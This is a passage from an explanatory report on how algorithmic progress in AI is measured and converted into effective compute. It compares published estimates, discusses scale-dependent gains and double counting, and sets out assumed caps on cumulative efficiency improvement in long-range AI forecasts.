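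The three families give very different estimates because k is in an exponent. LLaMA implies 5× a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4× and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×, and together their intervals run from 1× to 50×. If b rises 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 implies 4.5× and a k of 0.12 implies 12×. LLaMA 3.1 has the low k, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it but found no good reason to exclude it.

Other ways of fitting the same data give both lower and higher results. Estimating k from every model with a compute estimate gave 2.7× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, and the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. A single regression on compute and release date gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, but it also has trouble separating the effects of algorithms and compute.

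The method also depends on compute estimates that leading developers do not confirm. It attributes to algorithms whatever gain remains after subtracting the effect of compute. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. If their training compute grew 5× a year, compute supplied 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, which leaves 0.28 for algorithms, or 5.3× a year. If their compute grew only 2.5× a year, the rate between GPT-4 and the largest known run as of September 2026, the same calculation gives about 11× a year for algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot measure algorithmic progress at the frontier much more accurately than they can estimate the compute used in secret runs. They also have to assume that a k from Meta's openly released models applies to models with unpublished training methods.

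### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an earlier result. Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms bring to the largest and most capable models, measured by how much more compute older algorithms would have needed to match them. Projecting the largest run's effective compute requires the rate of frontier progress, but catch-up progress is much easier to observe.

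Catch-up is likely to be faster because a follower knows that the result is possible and can tune its model to the tests that define it. It can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, whereas the developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy.

Ho and colleagues checked the 6× by measuring catch-up directly. For each of ten capability bands, 0.3 units wide, they found the first model to enter the band and tracked later models that reached it with less compute. The yearly gains ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The two highest, 300× and 400×, came from bands with only seven and nine models. Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable.

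Comparing the training compute of similarly capable models can give a misleading rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. The difference arose because the two developers decided to train models of very different sizes at about the same time.

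Hernandez and Brown argue that catch-up understates progress. Their measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own gains over earlier methods. For example, they suggest that DQN, an earlier game-playing system, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. In their view, new abilities of this kind might add a factor of 100 or more to measured gains. These factors are guesses, because nobody has scaled the old methods far enough to find out. Erdil and Besiroglu's results are consistent with this view, since the measured gain becomes enormous when early methods could not reach the target.

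The two biases have probably changed in strength over time. In 2012, developers could rarely train a model on the output of a stronger one. Today some train small models partly on the output of large ones, a practice called distillation, often without saying so. Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, but they note that even leading models such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger model. Including the known distilled models lowered the estimate only slightly, from 6× to 5× a year, so known distillation does not explain why their estimate is higher than the 2024 figure.

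### Training more after pre-training

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues counts only improvements in pre-training, so it leaves out better fine-tuning, the search methods some systems use while answering, and prompts that get a model to reason step by step. The 2025 study starts from benchmark scores of finished models, so it includes some of these gains, which probably explains part of the difference between 2.7× and 6×.

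The timing fits this explanation. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capability of the best models and found that it grew 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, algorithms would have contributed about 1.6× a year before the bend and 12× after. The evidence for the bend is not strong, since the same procedure wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

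Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, because they write out long chains of reasoning first. The 2025 study counts only training compute, so it treats score gains from longer reasoning as algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on a competition mathematics test and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

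### The cost of running a model

Gundlach and colleagues instead mainly measured the price of getting a given score from a finished model. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted the price against score and date. At a given score, the price of running GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, and that of the mathematics test by a factor of 11.7.

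Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition between providers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so providers cannot charge far above cost. For these models, the price fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, and dividing by the resulting factor of 1.43 leaves 3.2× a year for algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The mathematics test gives 3.3×.

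This result depends on which models they include. Across all open-weight models, not only those on the price frontier, the factor for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, so a given score became slightly more expensive once they removed hardware gains. The interval, 0.4× to 1.7×, is also consistent with modest progress. Gundlach and colleagues explain that many developers optimise for things other than price, such as speed. The rate also depends on the target score. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

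Falling running costs are also an uncertain guide to training efficiency, because a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. By one published estimate, each tenfold saving in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A projection already counts that extra training under physical compute, so adding the price decline as algorithmic progress would count part of the extra training twice.

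### Pooling the estimates

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into a single rate. The paper asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, which depends mostly on how cheaply finished models can do research. The running-cost estimate of 3.2× therefore gets half the weight. The 2024 language-model estimate, the ImageNet estimate of Erdil and Besiroglu and a retraining study get a sixth each. Tadepalli averages the natural logarithms of the yearly factors:

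**1/2 × 1.17 + 1/6 × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92, or about 2.5× a year**

The range is 1.5× to 7.5×. The 0.09 stands out because it counts only part of the gain found in the retraining study. According to Tadepalli, that study found a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the run. The average includes only the remaining factor of 2.6, or 1.1× a year. Using the whole gain, about 2.2× a year, would raise the pooled rate from 2.5× to 2.8×. Whether to do so depends on whether the gain holds at the scale of future runs.

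The weights suit Tadepalli's question better than projections of training compute. The three training estimates alone, weighted equally, average 1.9× a year, or 2.5× if the retraining study's whole gain is counted. The pool also omits the 6× figure from 2025. If that figure shared the training half of the weight equally with the other three, the pooled rate would be 2.9×.

The central figure therefore stays between about 2× and 3× a year under quite different choices, but the pooled range is too narrow. Tadepalli bases its width on the uncertainty within each study and does not add the disagreement between the studies' central estimates, so the range excludes one of its own inputs, 1.1×.

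The table gives every result as a yearly factor, with halving times converted.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match a 2014 translation system | three years | 4× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for ImageNet accuracy | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
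| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Retraining study cited by Tadepalli | Gains that are the same at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, most capable models | to late 2025 | 6× | 1–50× (three model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Catch-up to earlier capability levels | to late 2025 | 10× (median) | 2–400× (ten bands) |
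| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open-weight models at a given GPQA Diamond score, after hardware gains | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | mixed | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |

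## When can an algorithmic gain be counted as extra compute?

Multiplying physical FLOP by a measured rate of algorithmic progress treats a better method as equivalent to a bigger cluster, which is valid only under a strict condition.

### One number or a curve?

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise, with the old method, to match the new method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares two models trained with the same compute C, one using the old method and one using the new. It then estimates C′, the compute the old method would need to match the better result, and divides C′ by C. Both runs have to use their compute well, because waste in the old run would inflate the gain. The estimate of C′ is usually the weak step, because often nobody has trained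 the larger model with the old method.

The answer applies to one value of C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (a separate study from the one on running costs), therefore define the gain as a function of compute. A single multiplier k is valid at every scale only if

**performance of the new method at compute C = performance of the old method at compute k × C, for every C**

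On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new curve is then the old curve moved sideways, with its shape unchanged.

It is easy to find a case where this fails. Suppose the remaining error, meaning the part that more training could still remove, falls as C^-0.30 with the old method and as C^-0.33 with the new one. C counts compute in multiples of the point where the two methods tie. They reach the same error when

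**C_old^-0.30 = C_new^-0.33, so C_old = C_new^1.1 and the gain is C_old / C_new = C_new^0.1**

The gain is 4× at C = 1e6 and 8× at C = 1e9, where C is compute divided by the compute at which the two methods tie. If they tie at 1e12 FLOP, an experiment at 1e18 FLOP would measure a 4× gain, while a run of 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would gain about 30×. If the new method's scaling curve were flatter than the old one's, the small experiment would instead overstate the gain at the frontier.

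A gain like this also grows without any new ideas. If developers kept using the same new method and made their runs 5× larger each year, the gain would grow by a factor of 5^0.1, or 17% a year. A researcher who fitted a trend to those models would report 17% annual algorithmic progress, even though larger runs caused all of it.

When the curves are not parallel, the gain reported at a given compute level also depends on whether that level refers to the old method's run or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues use the new method's. Indexed by the old method's compute, the gain in this example is 3.5× at 1e6 and 6.6× at 1e9.

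### The transformer's growing advantage

Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of small sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, and subtracted 1.9 for the part that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell with training compute C as C^-0.093 for a modern transformer and C^-0.067 for the LSTM.

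| Where the two designs are compared | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches at about 1e15 FLOP | 7.9× |
| Loss of 4.4, at about 3e16 FLOP | 29× |
| Compute levels of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77× |
| Compute levels of 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP (extrapolated, with an early transformer recipe) | 352× |

The first two rows show the same experiment at two performance thresholds. A harder target requires more compute, and when the curves diverge, the gain grows with compute. This explains much of the threshold dependence in other studies, such as the image-recognition result in which progress looked far faster at a harder accuracy target.

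The extrapolated rows are much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360×, including other improvements. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the fitted loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, moves that total to between 485× and 35,860×. Other writers quote different totals, including Tadepalli's 6,930×, apparently from earlier versions of the paper.

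Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that Gundlach and colleagues kept their LSTM experiments below 1e17 FLOP, then extrapolated across more than five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and almost none learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

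The gain from the 2022 rebalancing of model size and training data also depended on scale. The rebalancing replaced a 2020 rule with one that calls for more data. The paper's formula gives a gain of 1.2× at 1e20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3e22 and about 18× at 1e24. These figures apply only if developers had followed the old rule exactly, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

Some algorithmic gains shrink as training runs get larger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 reply to Gundlach and colleagues by the research non-profit Forethought, cites a study in which filtering out poor training text helped small runs, helped less as compute rose, and eventually did harm. Poor text hurts small models more because they have less capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat the same material many times.

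The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Mixture-of-experts transformers activate only some of their parameters for each token. For a series of these models, each trained with more compute than the last, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. Forethought thinks the constant 2× is too low, and cites one estimate of 7× at 1e22 FLOP and another of 20× at 1e20 FLOP, each of which rises with compute.

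Both references are valid, but they suit different questions. A forecaster who measures effective compute in LSTM FLOP must also state the compute needed for a given ability in LSTM FLOP, which would be an enormous number. The error comes from applying a rate measured against an obsolete method to a base year in which every developer already used the new one.

### Gains that need more compute

Compute and algorithms are no longer separate inputs if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their total gain, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and the rebalancing of data and model size, both of which became more valuable as training runs grew.

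Forethought estimates how much the gain depends on the scale of training runs, using an earlier version of the paper's figures. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If developers had kept their runs at 1e18 FLOP throughout, it would have risen 155×, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer.

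With the fitted exponents above, the transformer's gain over an LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39. While training compute grows 5× a year, this scaling alone multiplies the measured gain by about 1.9 each year. Once spending reaches its ceiling and compute grows only 1.44× a year, the factor falls to about 1.15. A forecaster who slows the growth of physical compute but keeps the old algorithmic rate will therefore overestimate effective compute. This would be true even if a developer had unlimited compute for experiments, because the gain depends on the size of the final model.

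Larger runs may also be necessary to notice a gain. A researcher testing at small scale could reject a method that is worth 100× at the frontier. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably also needs a minimum scale, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces few successes to reinforce. Forethought calls the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has published how the gain from that kind of training changes with compute.

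Scale dependence doesn't explain all algorithmic gains. Epoch AI points out that AI systems improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is more easily explained by better data than by a gain that only larger runs can unlock. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction, because larger runs could enable methods that don't work at all today. A forecaster can reasonably assume that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, but can only guess by how much.

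### Gains that do not multiply

Multiplying the separate gains from several algorithmic improvements can overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four parts of a modern transformer to their 2017 versions. The gains measured by reverting one part at a time multiplied to 3.55×, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. For the step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, compared with a measured 7.9×.

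Their explanation is that the parts of a design are tuned to fit one another. Putting one old part into a modern model creates a mismatch, which lowers performance more than the old part alone would. Each test attributes the effect of that mismatch to the part it removed, so the product of the test results includes the effects of all the mismatches.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 2026 experiment that compared better data with better model design by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×. The experimenters describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

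The recipe and data gains are independent in scores but not in compute. Multiplying the separate compute gains gives 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The product therefore overstates the joint gain about threefold.

The same experiment shows how much the metric matters. Training on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, gave lower benchmark scores than training on an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. One newer recipe scored below GPT-2's on the benchmarks at 1e19 FLOP but predicted held-out text better. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

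### Counting the same gain in two trends

Some software improvements let a chip do more arithmetic per second. For example, a chip performs about twice as many operations per second when a training program uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the run still needs the same number of operations, the compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP is exactly 1, and the benefit appears in price-performance.

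A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress in dollars or chip-hours would record a 2× gain from the same change. Multiplying that by the gain in price-performance counts the change twice and gives 4×. If the hardware trend covers only 16-bit speed and the algorithmic trend counts only operations, neither includes the improvement.

Faster code raises a similar problem. Flash Attention reorganises the transformer's attention calculation to save time and energy without changing the number of operations. Its benefit therefore counts as higher utilisation, which the price-performance formula already includes.

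Gundlach and colleagues avoided this overlap in their study of running costs by dividing out the fall in hardware costs. Treating their unadjusted 4.6× a year as algorithmic progress and multiplying it by a hardware trend of 1.43× would give 6.6× a year and count the hardware gains twice.

Observational studies can confuse the effects of compute and algorithms because the developers with the most compute often have the best methods. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that ignoring this correlation could make an estimated rate of algorithmic progress far too high or too low. In one case, the true rate might be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

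### When no amount of old-method compute would match

Davidson and colleagues applied their four-step calculation to techniques that improve a finished model. Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20×. The exact gain is unknown because nobody had trained a larger model without tools that matched Toolformer.

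For some questions there may be no upper bound. A model with no calendar can't work out today's date, however long it trains. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is undefined in such cases, because the old method's performance levels off below the target.

Gains of this kind are also limited to certain tasks. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human feedback, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900× at following instructions, more than 130× on some other language tests and none on many others. Multiplying a run the size of GPT-3's, 3e23 FLOP, by 3,900 gives 1.2e27 effective FLOP, over twice the physical compute of Grok 4. That figure applies only to following instructions and would be a very poor estimate of general ability.

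Many of these techniques make a model more expensive to run. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9× on many tests at about 10 times the running cost. Having it write 100 answers and choosing the best gave more than 26× on a mathematics test at 200 times the cost. Counting such gains as training compute leaves out the higher running cost.

The compute savings from distillation can't be counted as extra compute for the largest training run. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of about 33×. But if the largest model trained so far used 1e25 FLOP, spending another 1e25 FLOP on distillation wouldn't produce the equivalent of a 3.3e26 FLOP model, because there is no teacher that capable to copy. The 3% also leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

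Better data falls between these cases. It lets a run of a given size achieve more, so including it in the multiplier is reasonable if a much larger run can get enough data of the same quality. The public collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were mostly selections from the same web archive, which developers can refine only so far. They can commission new data or generate it with models, but a projection must include the money and compute this takes.

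A single multiplier also does not separate doing old tasks with less compute from doing new ones. *GATE* lists this among the limits of effective compute, along with its failure to distinguish many chips working in parallel from one faster chip. Tadepalli gives the example that no number of first-year computing students could replace a renowned AI researcher. Similarly, a method that runs ten times as many copies of a weak system does not necessarily produce the system that ten times the training compute would.

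### Could a new paradigm break the measure?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique of Cotra's forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raises the broadest objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected some shift in approach that nobody could express as algorithmic progress. The comparison is with aircraft, which engineers could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Asking how much extra engine power the new designs were worth would miss what had changed.

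The objection is to an assumption that compute-based forecasts state openly. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that, with 2020 ideas, some amount of compute would have been enough to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, if experts had two to five years to experiment with that compute. Under this assumption, better methods only reduce the amount needed. If no amount would have been enough, there is no level of effective compute at which such an AI arrives.

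Astral Codex Ten defends the measure on the grounds that it has worked so far. It argues that, as of 2026, improvements have looked like multipliers on compute, and no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred. It identifies two bends in the trends, the growth of training runs around 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but treats the second as too small to count. Epoch AI researchers could still quantify the second change, estimating that early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. *GATE* adds that leading AI companies use effective compute in their own planning.

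This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher can nearly always calculate a multiplier in hindsight. The transformer's replacement of the LSTM, the closest thing in the data to a change of paradigm, did fit the framework, but as a curve running from 7.9× to several hundred. Someone who measured 7.9× in 2017 would have badly underestimated the transformer's value at the frontier. Yudkowsky's objection also doesn't imply a later arrival date. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster approach before then.

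Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training a 2020 recipe at several sizes, predicting how much compute it would need to match a newer model, and then training it at that size. If it matched, the multiplier would be sound over that range. If it levelled off, the newer model would have an advantage that the older recipe could not gain from more compute. Nobody has published such a test near the frontier, where one run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would cost far less and still go well beyond the existing experiments. The harder part of Yudkowsky's claim concerns methods that don't exist yet, so it can't be tested until they do.

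### Using the figure safely

A figure for effective compute needs a base year and, if possible, a named reference method. A forecaster can compare "1e28 FLOP with the methods of 2023" to a compute requirement only if the requirement also assumes 2023 methods.

Counting an algorithmic gain as extra compute requires knowing which metric the gain was measured on. A gain in predicting text should not be treated as a gain in coding, and a gain from tool use should be counted only for tasks that use the tool. It helps to state whether the figure includes improvements from data, distillation and post-training. It also helps to measure the gain in FLOP, so that cheaper or faster chips are counted only once, under price-performance.

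Finally, the figure should come with the range of compute over which researchers measured it, and the uncertainty should widen with distance beyond that range. Suppose an experiment at 1e19 FLOP finds a gain of 10×, and a forecaster applies it to a run of 5e27 FLOP. If the new method's scaling exponent could be 10% higher or lower than the old one's (for example, 0.33 or 0.27 instead of 0.30), the gain at that scale could be from about 1.3× to 74×.

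## Is there a limit to cumulative algorithmic improvement?

At 3× a year, algorithmic efficiency rises about 59,000-fold in ten years and 3.5 billion-fold in twenty. After twenty years, a developer could match Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP to train, with 1.4e17 FLOP. That is less than a third of what AlexNet used in 2012, and one H100 could do it in about six minutes. Any model that extends the current rate for decades implies this result, though few people would forecast it directly. Long-range models therefore either cap the total gain or make each further gain harder to find.

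How soon a cap matters depends on the rate of progress:

**years until the cap binds = orders of magnitude of room left ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

| Room left | 1.4× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs (100×) | 13.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 OOMs (1,000×) | 20.5 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 OOMs (100,000×) | 34 years | 10.5 years | 6.4 years |
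| 12 OOMs | 82 years | 25 years | 15 years |

The slowest rate, 1.4× a year, is the one Cotra used for half of her hypotheses, and the other two are close to the 2024 and 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues. At 1.4× a year, a three-OOM cap would not affect forecasts until the 2040s, but at 6× it would affect any forecast beyond 2030. Raising the cap by one OOM would delay reaching it by almost seven years at the slowest rate but only 15 months at the fastest.

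### Cotra's six caps

Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI under six hypotheses, most of them based on the human brain, and gave each its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own cap. The last column of the table shows when progress would reach each cap if it continued at her rate from 2020.

| Hypothesis about the compute required | FLOP with 2020 methods (median) | Halving time | Room to improve | FLOP by 2100 | Cap binds |
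|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 1e26 | 2043 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 3e29 | 2040 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 3e30 | 2050 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3e31 | 2040 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 1e34 | 2047 |
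| Evolution: all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 1e36 | 2053 |

The horizon is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The caps average 3.2 orders of magnitude when weighted by the probability Cotra gave each hypothesis.

Cotra varied her assumptions about algorithmic progress because, in reasoning Hadshar quotes, a low compute requirement implies that the methods of 2020 are already fairly efficient, so there is less left to save and each saving should be harder to find. She also chose slower rates than the 13 to 16 months per halving in the studies she relied on. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as image recognition, but they can't do that for a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.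 Hadshar estimates that Cotra lengthened the measured halving times by a factor of about 1.7. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and she expected many readers to change these numbers.

Measured progress already accounts for much of the improvement these caps allow. At 2.7× a year, the 2024 estimate for language models, six years of progress compound to about 390×, which is well past the two 100-fold caps and close to the 1,000-fold ones. At 6× a year the total is about 47,000×, which exceeds every cap except the one for evolution. Either the caps are too low, or much of the measured gain on text prediction and benchmarks doesn't reduce the compute a transformative model needs. Cotra's argument about narrow tests supports the second explanation, but that argument has become harder to defend as the tests have broadened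 from labelling photographs to programming and graduate-level science.

### One cap with a wide range

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model sets a single cap on cumulative algorithmic improvement, drawn at random for each simulation. The draws follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude, and 80% fall between 2.2 and 12. The range comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, so it reflects informed opinion rather than measurement.

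The model multiplies the rate of progress in computer vision by a factor for how well that rate carries over to potentially transformative systems. This factor also comes from a poll, with a median of about two-thirds. With the numbers in the model's equations, efficiency grows about 2.3× a year from 2022, reaching the low end of the cap's range around 2028, the median around 2036 and the high end around 2055. The article's main text gives a lower starting rate, which would delay reaching the median cap until about 2042.

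In this model, algorithmic efficiency levels off by the same formula as spending. It follows the trend almost exactly until it is within a factor of ten of the cap, then its growth rate falls from nearly the full trend rate to nearly zero in about four years. A forecaster could not predict this slowdown from the earlier trend.

### A ceiling or a steeper climb

Other models set no fixed limit on efficiency and rely mainly on ideas getting harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this with a standard equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In it, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats λ as the returns to scale on effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the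 rate of progress, for example because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

Suppose efficiency is initially growing 3× a year, β is 1, and research effort stops growing. Efficiency is then 12 times its starting level after ten years and 23 times after twenty, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 900 years. Efficiency has no ceiling in this case, but for any practical forecast it is more tightly limited than under most of the caps above.

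A model can assume that cumulative algorithmic improvement has a hard cap, or only that further improvements get harder to find. Under a hard cap, a developer that doubles its research budget only reaches the same limit sooner. If improvements only get harder to find, growing research effort can sustain progress indefinitely. The choice of assumption therefore matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI systems take over research.

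Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both work this way. The AI Futures Model defines effort as the speed at which a developer can run experiments multiplied by its skill at choosing them, called research taste. An earlier model by the same group mistakenly left out the rising difficulty, so if AI systems doubled the speed of research, efficiency in that model grew twice as fast forever. Correcting this, along with lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research, made the group's median date for fully automated coding about two years later. Counting experimental compute as an input added roughly another year.

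Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines the two ideas. Its model has a parameter for the distance to "effective limits", the point where software can use compute no more efficiently, and the returns to research diminish as software approaches it. That seems the most realistic shape for progress, but a modeller still has to specify how far away the limit is. The analysis suggested that better data could improve learning efficiency by at least 3× and plausibly 300×, and a reader asked in the paper's discussion what ruled out 3,000× or 3,000,000×.

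### Where could a limit lie?

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and it learns from far less text than any language model. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, a brain performs the equivalent of about 1e27 FLOP between birth and age 32. Cotra raised the median for the hypothesis based on this figure to 1e28 because machines usually start out less efficient than their natural counterparts. If 1e27 is right, some learning method reaches human ability with that much compute, so algorithms can improve at least until they match the brain's efficiency.

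Cotra's caps look cautious compared with this figure. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, to which she gave the most weight, 2020 methods would need 3e34 FLOP, about 7.5 orders of magnitude more than a brain uses in a lifetime. Her cap allows three orders of magnitude of improvement, which leaves the best method of 2100 still 30,000 times less efficient than the brain. Her caps are therefore guesses about what researchers will find, not estimates of what is possible.

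A well-known weakness of the argument is that a newborn's brain already contains structure that evolution found over hundreds of millions of years. Counting that search as training gives the 1e41 FLOP at the other end of Cotra's table. Researchers might find an equally good starting point with far less compute, but the brain's existence doesn't prove that they can. Converting neural activity into FLOP is also uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The brain's compute is not a lower limit either, since evolution had to build the brain from living cells on a tight energy budget.

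A lower limit on the computation a task needs would have to come from mathematics, and some problems have one. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, needs at most 19.0 million, so no future algorithm can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

Nobody has proved a comparably useful bound for training an AI model, but one can work out a rough yardstick for image recognition. EfficientNet matched AlexNet's performance with about 1e16 FLOP. Reading every pixel of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once, at the usual resolution, takes about 2e11 operations, or roughly 50,000 times fewer. Even that isn't a true minimum, because a better method might need only some of the images. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, one team in the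 2022 forecasting tournament thought there were hard limits on the compute needed to train a strong image classifier, but the quoted passage gives no number.

In other fields of computing, algorithmic progress has continued for much longer than it has been measured in AI. Cotra cites mixed integer programming, which companies use for problems such as scheduling. With hardware held fixed, the time that the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. That is a total improvement of about 680,000×, or 5.8 orders of magnitude, which is more than Cotra allowed under any hypothesis. The comparison is generous to AI, though. The number of possible answers to these problems grows exponentially with their size, so a method that rules out large groups of answers early can save enormous amounts of work. It is not clear that learning from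 data involves as much unnecessary computation.

Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields of computing, which is also among Cotra's sources, found slower progress. According to a summary by the researcher Paul Christiano, which Hadshar reports, the compute needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months. At the slowest rate, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 30 years. Cotra gave the study less weight because it mostly covers tasks outside machine learning and predates the boom in that field.

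A record can also level off because people lose interest. OpenAI set up a public leaderboard for training efficiency on ImageNet, and forecasters in the tournament noticed in 2022 that nobody had submitted an entry. The best listed result was still the 44× improvement from 2019. Extending the earlier trend would have given 382× by the end of 2024 and 9,768× by 2030. Several forecasters expected much less, because they thought developers cared more about accuracy than efficiency or that image classifiers would soon be good enough. The superforecasters' figures imply growth of only 1.2× to 1.6× a year. The ImageNet record is weak evidence about a limit in language models, where developers have strong reasons to keep improving efficiency.

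### When compute for experiments runs short

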